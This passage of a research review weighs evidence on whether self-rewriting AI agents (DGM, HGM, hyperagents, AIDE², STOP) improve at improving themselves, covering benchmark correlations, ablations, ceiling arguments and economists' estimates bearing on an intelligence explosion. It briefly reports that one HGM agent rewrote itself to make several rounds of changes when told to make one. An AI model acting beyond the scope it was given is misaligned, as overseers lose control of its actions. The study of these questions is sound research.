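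*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* traces the idea of judging a change by its later results to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s. The algorithm undid a program's changes to itself if they had not raised its rate of reward in the long run.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof applies to a simplified setting in which only the final agent's score counts, every rewrite uses the same amount of resources, and proofs use none. It shows that CMP is a sensible target, but guarantees nothing about the estimate of CMP.

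### How far score and potential diverge

Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the DGM and HGM, then checked how well the measure each system uses to choose parents had predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. For SICA and the DGM, that measure is based on the agent's own score. For HGM, the researchers used the clade's pooled record, but left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant so that the score being predicted would not be part of the data used to predict it.

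| Guide to choosing parents | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM: agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM: record of the rest of the clade | 0.78 | 0.63 |

An agent's own score therefore accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in how well its best descendant did.

These figures give more weight to predictions backed by more tests. Without the weighting, HGM's lead on SWE-bench is much smaller (0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the DGM), but its lead on Polyglot is larger.

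The correlation would also likely be weak even if better coders were always better improvers. Scores on 60 tasks or fewer are noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. The first agent in the archive is usually one of the weakest, yet every later agent descends from it, including the best. And on SWE-bench, GPT-5 did the rewriting while the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, so an agent's score came from a different model than the one that would write its children.

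CMP is not a pure measure of skill at improving agents either. An agent writes its children, which then write its grandchildren, so its descendants may perform well because the agent was good at rewriting code or because its code was easy to build on.

The DGM's main assumption still holds as a tendency. All the correlations are positive, so agents that code better do have somewhat better descendants. But a rising benchmark score is poor evidence that a particular agent has become better at improving agents, and the DGM paper was wrong to treat it as a demonstration of that. The mistake affects the DGM's search less than SICA's, because the DGM also lets weaker agents become parents.

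If potential matters more than score, choosing parents by potential should lead to better agents. In a comparison with 800 tests per system, HGM, the DGM and SICA all started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. HGM's best agent solved 34, the DGM's 32 and SICA's 30, although SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. On Polyglot, HGM's best agent scored 30.5%, the DGM's 27.1% and SICA's 25.4%. The order is the same on both benchmarks, but a lead of two tasks could easily be luck. HGM had a clearer advantage in computing time, using less than half as many processor-hours as the DGM on SWE-bench. Some of that reduction came from running rewrites and tests in parallel, though, rather than from choosing better parents.

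One of HGM's agents rewrote itself to make several rounds of changes whenever it was told to make one. This changed how it improves agents, but a benchmark that tests fixing bugs in other people's code would measure that change only indirectly.

### An improver that is open to rewriting

Hyperagents let researchers measure coding skill separately from skill at improving agents, because the task agent, which attempts the benchmark, and the improver are distinct parts of one program. The improver starts out with access to earlier test results, but its one-line instruction does not mention scores or the purpose of the changes.

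Later improvers were much more systematic. Some summarised earlier test results before proposing a change, kept a table of scores and saved notes about what had worked. In a run on paper review, one improver noted that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh and generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining the two. Another improver added a check for lopsided answers. In one case, the task agent had been accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the correction, its accuracy rose to 63%. Some improvers also planned around the number of iterations left, making bold changes early and safe ones near the end.

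Zhang and colleagues emphasise that nobody asked for these features. That is impressive, but a person could have asked for most of them in a few sentences, and a sensible engineer who wanted the best possible improver would have done so at the start.

To see whether the changes to the improver mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with a version that kept the original improver throughout. They ran each version five times, for 100 iterations each, on paper review and on a robotics task, writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. It also includes a version of the DGM whose diagnosis step the researchers customised by hand for these two tasks.

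| System | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Original improver writes every rewrite | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The full system did significantly better than the version with the original improver on both tasks, which is firmer evidence than the DGM's own ablation. Its lead over the customised DGM was not significant, so the improver's changes to itself roughly made up for the help a person had given the DGM.

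### Moving an improver to a new subject

After 100 iterations on paper review, an improver might have learned only about that task. Zhang and colleagues therefore moved improvers from these runs to a task they had never worked on, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader receives a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and chooses one of four marks. Its score is the share of its marks that match those of human experts.

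They measured the improvers with a quantity called improvement@k, or imp@k:

imp@k = U(A*) − U(A)

A is the initial task agent, and A* is the best of up to k new task agents that the improver produces from A and its descendants. The researchers pick A* by its score on one set of tasks and calculate U on another. The improver stays fixed throughout, so the result depends on the skill it had at the start.

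They took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, chosen by how much its descendants had improved on it. For every candidate with at least three descendants, they multiplied each descendant's gain over the candidate by 0.6 for each generation separating the two, then averaged the results. A child that scored 10 points more than the candidate counted as 6, and a grandchild with the same lead as 3.6. They regarded this average as better evidence of skill at improving agents than an agent's own score, which fits what Wang and colleagues had found.

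A transferred hyperagent could do well because its improver was better or because its task agent was a better starting point. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues reset one part or the other to its original state by removing every edit to that part from the hyperagent's history. They allowed 50 iterations in each case.

| What they transferred to olympiad grading | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
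|---|---|---|
| Nothing: original improver and task agent | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Agent from the customised DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.010 |
| Whole hyperagent | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |
| Hyperagent's improver alone | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Hyperagent's task agent alone | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |

The improver clearly produced the benefit. All ten runs with a transferred improver gained at least 0.54, whether or not the task agent was transferred too. Of the five runs that transferred only the task agent, one gained 0.56 and the others gained 0.19 or less. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the DGM's zero gain that its earlier gains outside coding came from the hand-customised step, and that its agents had not become better improvers in general.

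This is the best direct evidence so far that such a loop can produce a better improver. The original and evolved improvers started from the same task agent and ran for the same number of iterations, on a subject that had not been used to develop the evolved improver. But their spending could differ, as in the other hyperagent experiments.

### A faster start, but no clearly higher finish

Fixing the output format could account for a large part of the 0.630 gain, because the starting score of zero came from a format failure, as it had in paper review. One evolved grader's prompt includes an estimate that about 35% of solutions belong in the top category. If that is roughly right, a program that gave every solution full marks in the correct format would score about 0.35, more than half of the 0.630. The evolved improvers probably did so much better than the original one largely because they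 looked at the results, saw that every answer had failed and found out why. The original improver had no instruction to look at the results, and in most runs it was still at or near zero after 50 iterations. Learning to check the results is a real and very useful gain in improving skill, but an improver can learn this only once.

A longer experiment suggests that the advantage fades. Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing and ran the system for 200 iterations. The best graders reached a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720) in runs that started from the transferred hyperagents, and 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680) in runs that started from scratch. The difference is not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues reply that an extra point is harder to gain at this level than near zero. That is a fair reason to care about a small difference, but it doesn't show that this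 one is real. However, five runs of each kind are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a faster start than for a higher end point. The faster start also required earlier work, since each transferred hyperagent came from a run of 100 iterations on other tasks. Someone who only wanted a mathematics grader might have done as well by using those iterations on grading. The earlier run would make more sense for someone who could use the same improver on many new subjects.

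The imp@50 metric is also limited because it measures how well an improver improves task agents, not how well it improves improvers. The 200-iteration runs did let improvers rewrite themselves. If a transferred improver were also better at improving improvers, its lead should have grown during the run, but the runs that started from scratch nearly caught up.

### The ignition test

The original hyperagent improver was a weak baseline. Srikanth and colleagues used a stronger one, Weco's human-built agent, in AIDE²'s ignition test.

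Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE₄₇, which the human-built agent had written at step 47 of the main run. It was the best agent from the first 50 steps of that run. The test had two arms, both with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to improve. AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting in one arm, and the human-built agent did it in the other. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

The best agents from the two arms had almost the same mean grade, 0.780 when AIDE₄₇ did the rewriting and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. AIDE₄₇'s arm approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other arm. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and do not claim that either agent is better at improving agents.

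They are right to be cautious, because the test is noisy at two levels. A research agent may do well on a task in one run and badly in the next, so its grade depends partly on luck. If a lucky grade leads the outer loop to accept a poor rewrite, every later step builds on that rewrite until another one gets a higher grade. One such accident in three runs could easily change an arm's average by more than 0.002. The difference in speed is more interesting, since reaching the same level in half the steps would be a large advantage. But one or two lucky early rewrites could also have produced it. Srikanth and colleagues did not run the final agents on the held-out benchmarks, which would have shown whether the gains in each arm were general. They say that running those tests, together with the extra runs needed for a firm conclusion, would be prohibitively expensive.

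Even without the noise, the final grades might not have shown which agents were better improvers. The main run, which continued from AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent in charge, ended at 0.778. If no scaffold can get a grade much above 0.78 with this base model on these tasks, good and mediocre improvers would all end near that grade and differ only in how fast they reached it.

The test also gave both arms the same number of steps rather than the same amount of money. AIDE²'s fixed budgets favor agents that spend less on each attempt, so if AIDE₄₇ succeeds partly by getting more attempts per dollar, a comparison at equal steps would not show that advantage.

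Still, the test illustrates why skill at a benchmark is not enough to show that an agent is better at improving agents. AIDE₄₇ was at least as good a research agent as the human-built one. It scored 1713 to the human-built agent's 1511 on the held-out programming contests and 0.730 to 0.708 on machine-learning competitions, and the two tied on research codebases. The outer loop had even selected it on three kinds of task that included improving AI agents. Yet when AIDE₄₇ was used to improve a research agent, it had no clear advantage over the human-built one.

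### What each reading can fairly claim

Supporters of the feedback-loop reading can argue that an automated loop has produced a better improver than the one it started with, and that the new skill carried over to an unfamiliar subject. They can also argue that AIDE₄₇ replaced the human-built agent with no obvious loss. Once people have supplied a first improver, the loop may be able to continue without that improver. But neither experiment replaced the improver more than once, and compounding would require a series of replacements.

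Supporters of the bounded-search reading can point out that the evolved improvers were far ahead of an improver with one line of instructions, but not detectably ahead of one that engineers had refined for two years. Benchmark scores have followed the same pattern, so gains in improving skill may also come mostly from catching up with what people already know. But the tie in the ignition test does not show that improving skill has stopped growing, because with three runs in each arm, the test could have missed a sizeable advantage.

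HGM's results weaken the argument that an agent that codes better is automatically better at improving agents. The feedback-loop reading of the DGM depends on that argument. The results also suggest that existing loops have been selecting for the wrong thing, or at least for something only loosely related to skill at improving agents. A loop that selected improvers for the gains they produce might make faster progress, but it would need much more computation, because the only sure way to grade an improver is to let it improve something. In the olympiad experiment, measuring one improver once took 50 iterations, more than half as many as the DGM's entire run.

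## Whether gains grow or shrink from round to round

Agents that keep getting better at improving agents could still progress more slowly each round, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the agents get better at finding them. For an intelligence explosion, the agents' ability would have to keep pace with that difficulty for many rounds. The evidence comes partly from benchmark scores, which can't rise forever, and partly from economists' estimates of how much AI progress a given amount of research produces.

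### Why gains under a ceiling must shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a short proof that repeated revision must slow down if quality has a maximum. Suppose an agent starts with work of quality V₀, and round t raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ, which is always positive. After T rounds,

expected quality ≥ V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

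If quality can never exceed some ceiling B, then however many rounds there are,

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If an agent improves in every round but its quality has a ceiling, the gains must eventually become negligible, because gains of at least some fixed size would pass any ceiling if they kept occurring. For example, an agent that starts at 20% on a benchmark has 80 percentage points left to gain, so at most 80 rounds can gain a full point, even if it runs for a million.

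The proof doesn't establish when the slowdown begins. An agent that starts at 20% could gain 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in its first five rounds and still be only at 51%. Gains can therefore accelerate for a while under a ceiling, and could do so for long enough to matter if the ceiling is far above human ability.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues apply the result to agents whose base model is frozen. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. Better tools let the same hands do more, but no rearrangement of the workshop makes the hands more dexterous. Their claim rests on two assumptions:

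- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes that the agent is able to make, even though the weights stay the same.
- The frozen model still sets an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold it can build will exceed.

Their example of the first is an agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then check patches it couldn't check before. If both assumptions hold, an agent with a frozen model will eventually level off, but a new tool may cause a burst of gains before then. Someone who checked only whether the weights had changed would miss that burst.

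Neither assumption has a proof. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues verified their algebra with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real agents. The second assumption is the same as the ceiling S* in the bounded-search argument. The DGM's new editing tools seem to support the first assumption, but they may only have reduced the number of attempts the agent needed to solve problems it could already solve. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish these possibilities but have not run it.

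Even an expanding set of possible changes would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. An agent could keep finding new tools, each less useful than the last, and its performance could level off.

### Why a flattening score decides so little

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it must flatten whether the agent is running out of ways to improve itself or rapidly becoming more capable. Flattening near the top of a benchmark therefore isn't evidence for one over the other.

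The choice of units can determine whether gains seem to grow or shrink. Suppose an agent's pass rate rises from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. The second gain is half the first in percentage points, but the failure rate halves both times. The ratio of solved to unsolved tasks rises from 1 to 3 to 7, so by that measure the gains are growing. The scores alone can't establish which measure best tracks the agent's ability.

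A curve that flattens well below 100% is more informative, but it still has several possible causes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote their own program to score an agent after every round, then tested it on patches known to be correct. The program rejected the correct patches for 23 of 50 tasks. If they had not checked, its faults would have flattened the curve and looked like a limit on the agent.

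### What happens when agents revise their own work

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues repaired the scorer and replaced some of the tasks, then gave a simple coding agent four rounds to solve each of 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They used two base models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran each task five times in every condition. They scored each attempt by the share of tests its code passed.

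The table shows the average gain in a run's best score so far and the share of unfinished runs that improved on the previous round. The shares come from the condition in which the agent saw its last patch and the target tests that still failed.

| | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: average gain, in points | 15.6 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Sonnet: unfinished runs that improved | 41.6% | 35.7% | 22.4% |
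| Haiku: average gain, in points | 9.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Haiku: unfinished runs that improved | 15.5% | 6.5% | 8.9% |

The average gains shrink, as expected from the proof, but part of the decline occurs because the loop stopped when a run passed all its tests, and later rounds counted as zero gain. Of the 275 Sonnet runs, the number with anything left to improve fell from 113 to 49.

The shares exclude finished runs, and Sonnet's share still fell, though the margins of error are wide. The remaining tasks were also the harder ones, so the decline doesn't show that Sonnet was running out of possible changes.

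More importantly, the agent revised its patches but not its scaffold. So the experiment shows diminishing returns within one fixed set-up, which supporters of the feedback-loop reading can accept. It can't show whether a better scaffold would have started a new round of gains.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at OnCorps, the software company where they work. They defined a session as a run of saved changes, or commits, made with AI less than four hours apart. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of lines added and deleted fell as the session went on.

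Human programmers' commits also shrink during a session, so this pattern does not by itself show that the process is converging. In 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, each commit was typically 0.86 times the size of the previous one, compared with 0.77 in the AI sessions. People tend to make large changes first and polish them afterwards. Frozen weights or a limited set of changes are therefore not needed to explain the decline in the AI sessions. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since a one-line correction at the end of a session may matter more than everything before it.

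### How many improvements chance would produce in AIDE²

AIDE² is more relevant to this question because its loop rewrites the agent. The main run accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which Srikanth and colleagues treat as evidence of a sustained trend. Their other two runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

A useful comparison is a search that never gets any better at searching. The calculation that follows is this reference's own. Suppose that the grades of 100 agents are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The highest of the first k grades is equally likely to be in any position, so the chance that draw k sets a new record is 1/k. The first draw sets a record automatically. The expected number of records after it is

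1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

AIDE²'s three runs averaged 4.3 accepted rewrites. If each rewrite were an independent draw, about one run in nine would have seven or more records, so even the main run's total is not very surprising. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore not evidence that the loop was speeding up.

The timing in the main run is a little more favourable. Random draws from a fixed distribution would produce about 1.9 records in the first nine steps and 2.3 in the next 90, because each record is harder to beat than the last. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in the first nine steps and five afterwards. Building on the best agent so far may have helped it keep finding improvements. But this is the most successful of three runs, and a difference of that size could still be luck.

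The comparison is rough. The initial agent was deliberately pared down rather than a typical draw, so early improvements were probably easier to find than the formula assumes. Some of the 99 proposals had bugs and were not graded, which reduces the number of draws, though even 80 draws would give about 4.0 expected records. The grades are also noisy, and even 100 equally good agents whose grades differed only by luck would produce about 4.2 records.

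The final AIDE² agent beat the initial one on all four held-out benchmarks, so luck can't explain all of the improvement. These benchmarks also allow a better comparison over time, because Srikanth and colleagues tested the agent from step 47 on them too.

| Held-out benchmark | Gain from start to step 47 | Gain from step 47 to step 85 |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | +177 | +77 |
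| MLE-Bench, percentile | +0.052 | −0.008 |
| FML-Bench, % improvement | +4.7 | +0.2 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | +0.536 | −0.005 |

Most of the general improvement came by step 47. After that, performance clearly improved only on the programming contests, and by less than half as much as before. On this evidence, the gains in the main run shrank.

The bounded-search reading would predict this slowdown, but it isn't a fair test of the feedback-loop reading. The same human-built agent wrote every rewrite, so nothing in the loop could offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The slowdown does show how much difficulty an agent that got better at rewriting would have to offset.

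### The returns to AI research

Economists avoid the problem of capped scores by measuring something that has no obvious maximum, such as how efficiently software uses computing power. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, the software level has doubled. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is the software level and R is all the research effort so far,

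S is proportional to R^r

Suppose AI does all the research and the amount of computing power stays fixed. Doubling the software level then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But to double the level again, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. With twice as many researchers to do it, the time changes by a factor of

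2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about six years at r = 1.2 and 53 years at r = 0.7. At r = 1.2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a little over nine years. That is physically impossible, so the model must fail at some point, but even a few doublings in quick succession would be a dramatic change.

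The amount of work grows because researchers can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they use for training and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, so later researchers have to look for other improvements.

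When r is below 1, each improvement to AI still helps produce the next one, but not by enough to keep up with the growing difficulty.

### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

In work for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*) estimated r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. If taken at face value, these estimates would be high enough for an explosion, but their uncertainty ranges also include values below 1.

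They also tried a method based on staff and computing power at OpenAI. In continuously compounded annual rates, spending on computing power grew by about 1.3, staff by 0.85 and training efficiency by 1.1. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, r works out at

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is very close to the threshold, so a modest error in any of the inputs would change the answer. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the errors may be large. OpenAI benefits from academic research that the calculation leaves out. If that research grew more slowly than research at the companies, including it would raise r. Paper counts have a similar problem, because ideas move between fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research.

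The output is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured progress may have come from better training data, or from a handful of methods whose benefits increase with the size of the training run. If so, part of the apparent software progress depended on growing computing power and would be harder to repeat without it. But the same article also argues that some earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion used estimates that were too conservative, so they may have understated its likelihood.

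Another problem is that the estimates are based on training efficiency, but the number of automated researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency at a similar rate.

Having more AI researchers is also different from having better ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably change very little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore models two returns separately. Efficiency returns measure how far better software expands the supply of AI labour, and capability returns measure how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people can currently do. In this model, progress accelerates without limit only if the smaller of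 the two exceeds 1. A laboratory with efficiency returns of 1.5 and capability returns of 0.6 would have plenty of AI labour, but the tasks that still need people would hold back its progress.

These estimates cover whole fields or companies. Nobody has calculated r for the DGM, hyperagents or AIDE², and a rise in a benchmark score is hard to convert into doublings. The estimates are therefore evidence about whether a laboratory-wide loop could accelerate, but provide little evidence about whether a scaffold loop already does.

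### The compute-bottleneck objection

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and better software does not increase the supply of chips. Critics of the explosion argument therefore say that a growing population of AI researchers would soon be waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists separate possible bottlenecks in computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training new models, as well as in human labour.

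AIDE² had the same problem on a small scale, because even an improver that could generate a thousand rewrites an hour would have had to wait for them to be graded.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this matters under a standard assumption, in which extra researchers always help but add less when computing power stays fixed. Since they give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies effective research input by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. An explosion would then require r to exceed 3, and all their estimates are lower. At r = 1.2, each doubling of the software level would take about 1.4 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times.

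Extra researchers might help even less than that. Economists often describe research input with the formula

F = ( ½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ )^(1/ρ)

where L is labour and K is computing power, both set to 1 at today's level, and the two have equal weight. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning that a shortage of one eventually limits what the other can achieve. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and F approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, that is 2⁵, or 32.

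Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a similar case, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could make software progress only about 30 times faster. This would rule out endless acceleration, but a year of progress would take about 12 days, so a compute bottleneck could come too late to prevent a very abrupt change.

Whether gains grow or shrink depends heavily on how well extra thinking can replace extra computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the paper's basic model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. When the growing size of the leading AI models is taken into account, the two are complements, so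 a shortage of chips would hold back research. The same data therefore support either conclusion, depending on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models.

AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, or by choosing lines of research that need fewer experiments. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But all the historical estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that r would be lower than past data suggest if computing power grew slowly or not at all.

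In practice, laboratories keep adding chips. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI's computing power more than doubled in a year. The objection is strongest against an explosion driven by software alone, and weaker against a rapid rise driven by both AI and new data centres.

### How many AI researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips, adding researchers doesn't always speed up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. AI research has similar delays, since some computations must wait for the results of others.

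Trammell argues that an explosion therefore requires both r above 1 and a fast enough rise in the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, r above 1 is still enough, but if it rises more slowly, the explosion will be slower or may not happen. AI agents can share code and results instantly, so replacing people with them could raise the limit a lot at first, but nobody has measured how quickly it would rise after that.

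This gives self-rewriting agents a possible role in a larger feedback loop. The code that divides work among agents and combines their results is part of the scaffold, and a system that improved it would let a laboratory use more AI researchers. But better coordination can't help much if all the agents have the same weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 runs of their coding agent, using two Claude models and three forms of feedback. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the runs failed, and at least one task was not solved in any run. Agents built on models from different companies might have failed on different tasks, but the researchers did not test any.

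## Whether better base models make the loop stronger

An agent with a frozen model will probably level off sooner or later, but laboratories release new models every few months. If each new model also made the self-rewriting loop more productive, a slowdown within any one run would matter much less. People who expect this often merge three different claims:

- Starting point: a better model scores higher before any self-editing.
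- Gain: a better model improves more by editing its own scaffold.
- Transfer: a scaffold that evolved with one model still helps the next one.

Only a larger gain from the loop with better base models would imply that the loop scales. A higher starting point may just mean that the model needs the loop less. If the loop's changes transfer to new models, a laboratory doesn't have to start again with each one, but that isn't in itself self-improvement, just as a text editor doesn't improve itself by staying useful to a better programmer.

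### Points gained and failures removed

Models that start from different scores are hard to compare. Suppose a weak model and a strong one both edit their own scaffolds:

| | Before | After | Points gained | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 50% | 30 | 30/80 = 37.5% |
| Strong model | 80% | 92% | 12 | 12/20 = 60% |

The weak model gained more than twice as many points, but the strong model removed a larger share of its failures. The strong model couldn't have gained 30 points however well it edited itself, because it had only 20 left to gain. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, therefore measure improvement by the share:

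g = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

This measure has problems too. Agents tend to fix their easy failures first, so halving a 20% failure rate may take more skill than halving an 80% one. Noise also matters more when the starting score is high. On a 60-task test, a model that starts at 80% has 12 failures, and two lucky successes would remove a sixth of them.

### STOP's three models

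STOP provided the first evidence, in 2023, that the gain depends on the model. Its average score rose with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues found that only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved the score by at least 3%. The score fell more slowly with Mixtral because Mixtral mostly made harmless changes, such as rewording prompts and adding documentation.

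GPT-3.5 started higher, at 65% to GPT-4's 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 writing more complex programs that timed out, such as one that trained a neural network for a thousand rounds. The starting scores would therefore have poorly predicted which model could improve its own scaffold.

GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its strategies, replacing random pieces of text, did little damage to short solutions but broke the improver, which was a longer program. In other runs, progress stopped because the loop selected an improver that accidentally returned the original solution unchanged, which was better than returning a damaged one.

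STOP is good evidence that self-editing requires some minimum competence, but much weaker evidence that gains keep growing above that minimum, because only one of the models it tested was above it. Zelikman and colleagues doubted that STOP would work consistently with any open model of the time. By 2026, the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could improve its own scaffold in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, so the minimum is no longer much of an obstacle.

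In STOP, the same model wrote the edits and ran inside the edited program. A better model might gain more because it writes better edits or because it makes better use of them. Later experiments separate these two explanations.

### Do better models write better edits?

Ursekar and colleagues at Scale AI gave different models the same job of improving another agent's scaffold. They kept that agent's base model, its tasks and the testing budget fixed, and based the final score on tasks the improver had never seen.

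On OfficeQA, a test of answering questions from documents, the starting agent scored 34%. Five successive GPT releases each removed more of the agent's failures than the one before, from 3% for the oldest to 49% for the newest. These reductions correspond to final scores of about 36% and 66%. Five Claude Opus releases removed between 37% and 59%. The newest did clearly better than the oldest, but the results did not rise steadily from release to release.

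This is strong evidence that newer models are better at improving agents, at least from a simple starting point. The starting scaffold had only about 130 lines of code and left obvious room for improvement. Ursekar and colleagues also didn't limit how much reasoning the improvers could do, so newer models may have done better partly by doing more of it. The skill was also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest GPT release in the series, removed only 3% of the failures on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, a change within the noise.

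Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, asked whether a strong model still needs people to design the improvement process. In their experiments, one model, the optimizer, revises a "skill", a text of instructions that another model follows when it works on tasks. They compared three ways of organising the revisions:

- SkillOpt follows fixed stages. It examines successes and failures separately, allows only limited edits, and keeps an edit only if the score improves.
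- GEPA runs an evolutionary search in which the optimizer can rewrite the text freely, but fixed rules decide which versions survive.
- In Open-Ended Optimization, the optimizer designs the process as it goes. At each turn it can inspect the evidence, run more tasks, revise the skill, return to an earlier version or stop.

With GPT-5.5 as the optimizer, the self-designed process beat SkillOpt in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. It beat GEPA in five of six and lost the sixth by 0.21 points. Xue and Yang then replaced the optimizer with weaker models but kept the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to follow the instructions. They tested this setup on LiveMath (advanced mathematics questions) and SearchQA (answering questions from search results).

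| Optimizer | LiveMath, self-designed | LiveMath, SkillOpt | SearchQA, self-designed | SearchQA, SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original skill) | 30.6% | 30.6% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No valid action | 55.6% | No valid action | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 49.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

On both benchmarks, SkillOpt's fixed process works better with the medium optimizer, but letting the optimizer design its own process works better with the strong one. Moving from Qwen3.5-27B to GPT-5.5 added 16 points on LiveMath when the optimizer designed its own process, but only 2 points under SkillOpt. A fixed process helps a weak optimizer but gives a strong one little room to use its extra ability. If this also applies to self-rewriting agents, experiments with a fixed outer loop may understate how much a better model would help.

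The reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. Each score comes from a single run, and on LiveMath the self-designed process lost by twelve problems out of 124 with the medium model and won by five with the strong one. The budgets also differed, because Xue and Yang capped the weaker models' self-designed runs at the number of tokens GPT-5.5 had used, while SkillOpt kept its full allowance. GPT-5.5 had typically used only about a third of SkillOpt's allowance for running tasks, so the medium model might have done better with more tokens.

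GPT-5.5 needed feedback, as well as knowledge of how to write good instructions, to get the small model to 65.3% on LiveMath. When it rewrote the LiveMath skill once without running any tasks, the small model's score fell to 27.4%. But the optimizer never edited itself, so this experiment tests an ability that a self-improvement loop needs and doesn't test the loop itself.

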